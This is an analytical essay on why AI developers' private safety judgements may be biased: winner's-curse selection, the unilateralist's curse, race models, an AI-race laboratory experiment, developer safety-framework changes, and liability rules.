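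Part of the explanation may be that reactors became safer. Trout's evidence for the insurers' accuracy includes Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a memo to the NRC's chairman. NRC staff had studied incidents that could have led to a damaged core and estimated how close each one came. They found several very serious incidents in the 1970s, including a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that accounted for 93 percent of the estimated danger in 1975. They found nothing similar in the 1980s, and attributed much of the improvement to changes after Three Mile Island, such as better operator training and more reliable emergency cooling.

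The memo is evidence that the risk fell, but it doesn't compare the risk with insurance premiums, and Taylor warned that the absolute level of risk was highly uncertain. According to the NRC (1983), a team assembled by the nuclear industry's own institute thought an earlier study of such incidents had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30. The team had assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work, and had added recent operating years without adding any incidents from those years.

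Nuclear insurers also didn't compete for customers in the usual way. *Nuclear Energy*, an actuarial paper from the 1960s, describes three pools of insurers. In 1966 one provided up to $57.35 million of liability cover and another up to $16.65 million. An owner could buy both policies to reach $74 million instead of choosing the cheaper one, so there was little opportunity for selection bias.

The pools' losses were also limited, since in 1981 they covered liability claims only up to $160 million. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, the private layer is now $500 million per site, and a second layer brings the total to more than $16 billion. The insurers may have priced their own layer well without a good estimate of the worst accidents.

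### Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks

Before September 2001, American commercial insurance policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. This neglect of the risk was an error insurers shared, not a result of selection. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout found that insurers reacted little to them. The 2001 attacks then caused about $80 billion in total damage, including $32.5 billion in insured losses.

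Life insurers had included pandemics in their models, using data from past epidemics, and they coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Many also believed that their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

Cyber insurance is the most competitive of the four markets, and its early record was good. Two large attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. The CrowdStrike software failure in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums afterwards. Trout notes that exclusions and limits on catastrophic claims contributed to these results.

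However, none of these events was close to the worst case. One 2023 estimate put the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe in the United States at $30 billion, ten times the loss from NotPetya. At that rate, insurers that greatly underestimated the chance of such an event would still have a 96 percent chance of avoiding it for ten years. Good annual results show that insurers priced ordinary attacks well, but provide little evidence about how well they priced the largest ones.

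Trout concludes that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when the probability is uncertain, but fail badly with risks they haven't considered. He adds that governments and other businesses missed the same dangers. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and recommends compulsory catastrophe insurance for leading AI developers. He says the company did not fund the research.

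Trout's distinction is hard to apply before a disaster. For example, cyber insurers' losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which created new opportunities for criminals, and so counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic. But the insurers already knew about cyberattacks and may have charged too little for them. He points out that losses later returned to their previous level relative to premiums, but that would be expected under either explanation because insurers had quickly raised their prices.

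## When one developer's estimate exposes everyone

An insurer that underestimates a hazard charges too little for a policy, but a developer that does so may expose people who had no say in the estimate to something harmful. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, a harmful act becomes more likely as their number grows, even if all of them mean well. They give the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. If nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, the temperature falls for everyone.

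### The chance that somebody acts

In their model, an act has the same value to the world whoever carries it out. Each party estimates this value with an independent error and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one and a mean of zero, so no party is biased.

Suppose the true value is −1, meaning that the act does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors. A single party acts only if it overestimates the value by more than that, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five parties, the world escapes the harm only if all five avoid this mistake. The chance of that is 0.84⁵, or 42 percent, so at least one party acts 58 percent of the time. In general, if each party acts with probability p,

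chance that at least one of n parties acts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True value of the act | 1 party | 2 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |

The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the lowest is too low by the same amount. An act worth −1 therefore looks slightly beneficial on average to the most optimistic of five parties. Extra parties raise the chance of an act by a larger factor when the act is more harmful. For example, an act worth −2 is about nine times as likely to happen with ten parties as with one.

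A party that reconsiders an act it has rejected gets another chance to go ahead by mistake. If five developers reassess a project a year later, with errors independent of their first ones, the chance that at least one of them has gone ahead rises to 82 percent, the same as with ten developers who each decide once.

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Austin plainly underestimated the danger, but he also wanted rabbits to hunt, so he doesn't quite fit a model in which everyone acts for the common good. In another case, in the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine,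 worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to know it had all kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

### Differences from an auction

In an auction or an insurance market, the winner pays for its own mistake and can learn from it. In the unilateralist's curse, nobody pays for the right to act and most of the harm falls on outsiders, so the party that misjudged the act may lose little and learn nothing. If the act is irreversible, that party can't use what it learns. Reversible acts are less dangerous, but others may waste effort undoing them, repeatedly if the party keeps acting.

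Cautious parties also have less influence than they do in a market, where a cautious insurer at least offers customers an alternative. A nation that decides against spraying sulfate does not stop another nation from spraying it. Each additional party able to act can only raise the chance that someone does, however careful that party is.

The size of an error also matters less for developers than for insurers. An insurer that underestimates a loss by 1 percent undercharges by about 1 percent, but a developer releases the same product whether its estimate of the net benefit is just above zero or far above it.

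### What the others' restraint implies

An insurer can correct for the winner's curse by assuming that its rivals' estimates were all higher than its own. A developer can reason similarly. Its decision matters only if no other developer acts, so it should judge the act as if all the others had considered it and decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make a party. They assume that acts are as often good as bad, and that the true values of acts vary as widely as the errors in the estimates. A party on its own should then act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four parties follow this rule instead of acting on any estimate above zero, the chance that at least one carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. The chance that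 at least one carries out an act worth +1 also falls, from almost certain to 94 percent.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, applies the same reasoning to a simpler case. Suppose any of fifteen scientists can publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has a 75 percent chance of judging it correctly. If they all act on their own judgment, a harmful paper gets published 99 percent of the time. But a scientist who thinks the paper is beneficial, and takes the silence of the other fourteen as a sign that they disagree, should stay silent too. If everyone reasons this way, silence is no longer evidence of what the others think, so each scientist has a reason to publish after all.

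The solution is for each scientist who likes the paper to publish it with a probability of about 15 percent. No scientist can then do better by changing strategy alone. They still publish a harmful paper 43 percent of the time and fail to publish a beneficial one 18 percent of the time. One scientist deciding for the whole group would make each of these mistakes 25 percent of the time, so fifteen rational scientists who can't communicate do slightly worse than one. A majority vote, however, would cut both error rates to below 2 percent.

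People may manage some of this reasoning. The essay cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues on juries that must be unanimous, in which individuals took into account that their vote matters only if everyone else agrees. But participants in most auction experiments corrected too little, and a developer would also need to know how many others could act and how widely their estimates vary.

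Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considered identical parties who share the same goals and can't communicate. He proved that if they all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone.

### When the curse weakens or reverses

If every party has a veto, the most pessimistic estimate prevails and the bias reverses. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution, for example. Suppose an act is worth +1 and a single party would approve it 84 percent of the time. If five parties must all approve it, they do so only 42 percent of the time. An act worth −1 goes ahead only if all five make the same mistake, which happens once in 10,000 cases. A veto therefore makes sense where the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, but elsewhere it blocks too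 many beneficial acts.

Shared errors weaken the curse. The chance that at least one of five parties carries out an act worth −1 is 58 percent if their errors are independent, 41 percent if they share half of their error variance, and about 26 percent if they share nine tenths of it. If they share all of it, they behave like a single party and the chance is 16 percent, but then either everyone sees the danger or nobody does, so no dissenter can warn the others.

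In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that the curse disappears if errors have an upper limit and the act's harm exceeds it, because no party will then act, however many there are. Errors that follow a bell curve have no such limit, and it would be hard to establish one for a new technology.

If the act is beneficial, having many parties is an advantage. One party would fail to carry out an act worth +1 in 16 percent of cases, but five would all fail only once in 10,000. This is the basis of a historical objection. Mavericks have often achieved things their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, argues that acting without general consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support more conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg,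 who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that some excess of unilateral action helped balance it.

The objection and the curse can both hold. In the model with equal numbers of good and bad acts, a single party achieves 71 percent of the value that an all-knowing one would. Five parties who each follow their own estimate achieve 53 percent, which is still much better than if nobody ever acted. This result assumes that the harms are no larger than the benefits, so it doesn't apply to a technology whose worst outcome is a catastrophe. A good record with ordinary inventions is also weak evidence about the risk of that outcome, just as years without an explosion are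 weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

### Rivals who know the danger

Rivals may accept a danger even if they have estimated it correctly. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recalls a dilemma from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, some physicists working on the American atomic bomb feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. But he settled on a risk limit of about three in a million, and the project continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower.

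Compton's case involved both error and rivalry. Polborn dismisses the precision of Compton's figure as fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had misjudged one ingredient. Compton also accepted a risk he had at first thought unacceptable, and he was in a race with Germany.

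*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) isolates the effect of rivalry. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Everyone knows these odds.

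A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, a share 1/n of the total. The gain and the cost balance when

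safety = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this figure is above 1. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The result changes when teams know one another's capabilities. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads its closest rival by 0.3 can safely hold that lead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3. If it were more careful, the rival could overtake it by cutting its own precautions almost to nothing, and would prefer that gamble to losing. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

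| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

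### The most reckless player sets the level

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, instead assumes that any player can cause the catastrophe. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The chance of crossing that threshold depends on the player with the loosest restrictions.

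A player that is more careful than the rest reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, which a less careful player determines. It therefore loosens its restrictions until all the players are equally careful. The player that values victory most, relative to survival, limits how careful they can all be. If the others were stricter than that player would tolerate, it would loosen its restrictions and they would follow.

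Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Let v be the value of victory to the keenest player as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Let a measure how much a technical lead helps. The chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is then

1 / [1 + n²/(n − 1) × (1 + v/n) / (a × v)]

If victory is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, the formula gives these results:

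| Number of players | A lead helps moderately (a = 3) | A lead is nearly decisive (a = 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A player whose technology is 10 percent stronger than a single rival's wins 57 percent of the time when a = 3 and 95 percent of the time when a = 30. These are also the best outcomes available, because a race in which everyone drops all restrictions is stable too.

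A single developer, with nobody to beat, would take no risk. Danger is greatest with two players, because with more rivals a small loosening of safety is less likely to bring victory, while a catastrophe is just as deadly for the player that causes it. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, more parties always mean more danger, because each one adds another chance of error. Counting developers is therefore not enough to tell whether the danger is rising. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases the danger, because a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to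 lose by reaching AGI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even for a player who would also suffer the catastrophe. Its model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and later arrivals gain little. In Polborn's model, reducing the advantage of a lead from nearly decisive to moderate cuts the risk between two players from 42 to about 7 percent, which suggests that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption.

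None of these players misjudges the danger. In Polborn's model, a player that underestimated the chance of catastrophe would loosen its restrictions much as one that cared more about winning would. The others would have a reason to match it even though they might know better, so rivalry would probably make the error worse. Cautious parties in a race may therefore give up their restraint, whereas in the unilateralist's curse they keep it even though it achieves nothing.

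### Knowledge of rivals' capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that developers should know as little as possible about one another's progress. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) show that this conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their own model, chance also affects the outcome, so a small lead raises a team's odds of winning without guaranteeing victory.

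When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may cut corners if they find they are close, or relax if they find they are far apart. If a small lead is decisive, the first effect is stronger and the knowledge is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. If luck matters more, the second effect is usually stronger, and rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own.

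Emery and colleagues also model races in which the loser's technology can cause harm. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. Each team also has less reason to be careful when the outcome depends partly on the other's efforts.

The information in these models is about who is ahead, not how dangerous the technology is. A shared study of the hazard could reduce errors without revealing who is ahead. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a test that shows an AI model can help design a weapon also shows how capable the model is.

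### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

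A player who chose Unsafe every time and won had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong even in the 90 percent version. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one switched to Unsafe once, that player would win the race with a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and would expect about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 7 points.

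Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10 percent version later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race.

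Among the other patterns the researchers looked for, the clearest was imitation. In a simple model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In more detailed models, the figure was 1.8 or 1.9 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for such differences, in an analysis they had planned in advance, the figure fell to about 1.3 and could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

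The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 27 percent in one model and 34 percent in another. Only the second result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people match a reckless rival, but little that falling behind generally makes them reckless.

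Fernández Domingos and Han also note that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Participants knew the exact risk and bore it themselves, whereas a developer has to estimate the risk and may impose most of it on others. An experiment that tested estimation error and rivalry together would give each player a separate, imperfect estimate of the danger, impose accident losses on bystanders, and compare players with and without rivals.

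## Whether private safety judgements are unreliable for this reason

AI developers largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to decide carefully, but it influences a company only through the company's own estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues warned that liability could therefore produce something like a winner's curse. The companies most eager to deploy would be those that judge their models the safest, "however irrationally", and whose models may not actually be the safest. They call this a strong reason to require certain precautions of every company developing sufficiently powerful models, whatever the company thinks of the risk.

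Trout expects the problem to be worse among start-ups. Founders tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk, and venture capital encourages this by rewarding a few huge successes. Founders also get little practice at judging catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are too rare to correct an underestimate as quickly as frequent accidents would. Trout concludes that the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

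Selection bias makes private safety judgements unreliable only if developers estimate the same hazard, make partly independent errors, deploy sooner or more widely when their estimates are low, fail to correct for the bias, and err by enough to change their decisions. These conditions are all plausible for AI developers, but there is little direct evidence for them, and some other causes of bad safety judgements are better supported.

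### One hazard or several

Each AI developer assesses its own model and safeguards, whereas bidders for an oil tract all assess the same tract. If a company deploys first because its safeguards really are better, its low estimate is correct, and liability law is working as it should.

Part of the hazard is common to all developers, though. They all need to know how much a model's help would matter to someone making a biological weapon, how easily people get around a given type of filter, and whether tests before release predict how a model behaves afterwards. A developer that gets these answers wrong will misjudge its own model.

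The situation is therefore like the choice among five sites for a chemical store, where some sites really were safer than others. If the real differences between models are as large as the errors in the estimates, the shrinkage formula implies that about half of the most confident developer's apparent advantage is real. That developer's model would probably be safer than most, but more dangerous than the developer believes.

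Developers probably also share many of their errors. They read the same research, and Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Shared errors reduce the selection bias but don't make the public safer, because they affect every developer's decision. They also reduce the benefit of a rule that uses the average of the developers' estimates instead of the lowest.

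### From a low estimate to an early release

Release dates depend on more than a company's estimate of the risk. A company that is a year behind can't release first, however safe it thinks its model is, and its computing budget may affect the date more than its view of the danger does.

Developers' safety frameworks link risk estimates to deployment. These company policies set out which dangerous capabilities to test for and which safeguards to apply if a test finds them. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is below a danger threshold can release it with fewer safeguards.

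Some frameworks also let one company's low estimate affect the others. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. A company might lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that this would hardly change the total risk, since anyone planning to misuse a model could already use the competitor's.

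OpenAI adopted such a clause in April 2025, with four conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

In February 2026, Anthropic changed a more basic commitment, which was to stop developing a model if tests showed that it might cross certain risk thresholds. Under the new policy, the company would no longer stop if a competitor had already released a similar model, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing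 ahead".

Clauses like these can let the least worried developer set the standard for everyone. If one company underestimates a danger and releases a model with weak safeguards, a second company that estimated the danger correctly may then relax its own. Van der Merwe and colleagues feared this kind of contagion, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives to act responsibly.

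A company can also misjudge its rivals because, as GovAI points out, it can't easily evaluate a competitor's model or be confident that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This can lead to selection bias too. If a company assesses four rivals and compares itself with the one whose safeguards look weakest, that rival's safeguards will on average be stronger than they look. A company that promises to stay slightly ahead of the weakest rival may then end up behind it.

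GovAI adds that the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, and mentions accidents such as a model giving harmful health advice. If a patient follows one model's bad advice, bad advice from another model does not reduce the harm to that patient.

However, the clauses are poor evidence that low risk estimates lead companies to deploy. A company that invokes one may think its model is dangerous and release it anyway, because a rival has already created the danger. This situation is closer to Polborn's race, in which everyone knows the risk, than to a winner's curse.

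### Whether developers correct for the bias

The standard reply to such arguments is that the winner's curse harms only those who fail to allow for it. A developer that understood the selection effect could raise its risk estimate before deciding, as a rational insurer does.

Correcting for this selection bias is harder for a developer than for an insurer. Bidders in laboratory experiments learned to correct for it only after repeated auctions with visible results, and even then they corrected too little. AI developers have not had a catastrophe to learn from, and their rivals have reasons to keep quiet about models they decided not to release.

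A developer may also be too reassured by a rival's release. The earlier model of the unilateralist's curse can illustrate this for an AI model whose release is worth either +1 or −1 to the world. If one particular rival assesses the AI model and decides to release it, the odds that release is beneficial rise by a factor of 5.3. But if the developer knows only that at least one of five rivals released it, the odds rise by a factor of just 1.7, because at least one of the five would probably release even a harmful model.

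Developers do sometimes raise their estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to update the public version. In August the company raised two of its four main risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that month's report. One of the increases came after the discovery of a gap that the company had overlooked for eleven months in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

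These revisions show that the company is willing to correct known errors. To correct for selection, it would also have to add a margin for errors that nobody has found yet, because a developer about to go first is probably the most optimistic.

### When the error changes a decision

A biased estimate does no harm if the developer would have made the same decision with an unbiased one. Suppose courts make developers pay for all the harm they cause, so a developer releases a model only if its estimate of expected damages is below its expected profit. The table shows the chance of a release when the true expected damages are larger than that profit. In the table, the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two or ten.

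| Profit as a share of true expected damages | Factor of 2, one developer | Factor of 2, at least one of five | Factor of 10, one developer | Factor of 10, at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 37% | 90% | 46% | 95% |
| 40% | 9% | 39% | 35% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 16% | 58% |

Mistaken releases are common when the profit is almost as large as the damages, but each does society little net harm. A mistake is serious when the damages are ten times the profit. Developers almost never make that mistake if their estimates scatter by a factor of two, but if the estimates scatter by a factor of ten, at least one developer in a group of five makes it more often than not. The 2024 argument therefore matters most for hazards that are very harmful and very hard to estimate.

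Catastrophic risks from AI are probably in this group, but the scatter between estimates is hard to measure. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low", and a rival that uses the same word could have an estimate ten times higher or lower.

The bias would also matter less if profits were so large that every developer would release regardless of its risk estimate. The public would then face the full danger, but selection among the estimates would not be the cause.

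### Other reasons for bad judgements

Selection bias can arise even if every developer is honest, unbiased on average and able to pay for any harm. A developer that is dishonest, biased on average or unable to pay for some harms may be too willing to release a model for a different reason, and the evidence would look different.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
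| Selection | Developers tend to release the models whose risk they underestimate | Estimates are right on average across all models, including those held back, but too low for released models, especially where there are many rivals |
| Overconfidence | Developers underestimate risk in general | Estimates are also too low for models held back, and for developers without rivals |
| Motive | Developers want to release and adjust their judgement to fit | Published estimates are lower than private ones, or ratings fall before a launch without new evidence |
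| Limited liability | Developers ignore losses they can't pay for | Estimates are accurate, but companies with more to lose take more precautions |

Trout's argument about founders combines selection with overconfidence. An overconfident founder would be dangerous even without competitors, and competition favours the most overconfident. Trout also describes a form of optimism in which people judge the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower. Researchers could test for this by asking each developer to estimate both its own risk and the typical developer's. If nearly all rated themselves safer than the typical developer, many would have to be wrong.

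There is some evidence of motive. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, found that companies seem to break their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it had classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The group argues that under OpenAI's own framework that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer didn't intend. If the group is right, the problem was what OpenAI did after giving the model a high rating, not a low estimate.

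How much limited liability matters depends on the size of the harm. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Ramakrishnan considers harms of a trillion dollars or more, which would bankrupt even the richest of these developers.

These causes are hard to separate in practice. Harrington and Danzon had the same difficulty with insurers, although they had far more data. For AI developers, the most useful evidence would be risk assessments of models they decided not to release, but outsiders seldom see those assessments.

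### An outside check on a risk report

Anthropic, for example, has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then, since faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

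According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. METR also reviewed public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

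Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's estimate may apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because the company redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were proprietary and could help competitors speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's independence because METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

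Even so, the case is evidence that a developer's published judgement can be too favourable on a question that matters for safety, and that outsiders with enough access can discover this. It's weak evidence of selection, because there were no comparable estimates from other developers to show whether Anthropic's was unusually low. The criticism was also of the public version of the report, so the problem may have been what Anthropic chose to publish rather than what it believed.

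Shared error may also have contributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither was deciding whether to release a model, so competition can't have selected their estimates for being low.

A developer that discloses more gives critics more errors to find, so a simple count of known mistakes could make the most open developer look the least reliable. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

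In a better test, several developers would estimate the same quantity on the same date, such as how much AI had accelerated their research, and outsiders would then measure it at each company. If selection were the cause, the developers who went on to deploy first should have underestimated the most. An error of the same size at every company would suggest a shared mistake.

### Liability and the incentive not to look

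Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 argument, has since objected that relying on liability also discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests its product thoroughly can cite the tests as proof of reasonable care. But its records can also help victims show that the product injured them and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid investigating risks, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

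Liability can even favour a riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it in an attack. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the hacker used.

Selection bias could get worse if developers investigate less, because their estimates will be less accurate. If they also keep their findings to themselves, more of their errors will be independent, which could increase the bias further.

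The form of liability also matters. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it takes no precautions. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1 percent. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent.

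Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime. The advanced one costs $40 million more and reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, although it reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, choosing it over the basic one saves the developer $50 million in expected losses for an extra $40 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but that regime costs $190 million more than the basic one and can't save the developer more than $50 million.

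Now suppose the developer believes that all these risks are a tenth of their true size. With no precautions, it expects to lose $10 million. The basic regime would cost $10 million to save $5 million, and the advanced one would cost $50 million to save at most $10 million. The developer therefore takes no precautions under either rule. A negligence rule can partly correct for the effect of limited assets, but a developer that greatly underestimates the risk will still take too little care.

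*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends liability against the original argument. Weil argues that regulators also have to estimate the risks, and must do so earlier and with less knowledge of the technology than the developers. A jury at least knows how a particular system failed. Weil also favours strict liability because it rewards developers for finding new safety measures, while negligence requires only established ones.

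Weil has since argued that negligence law can't hold a developer liable when its model fails in a way nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the decision to release such a model as careless in itself. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

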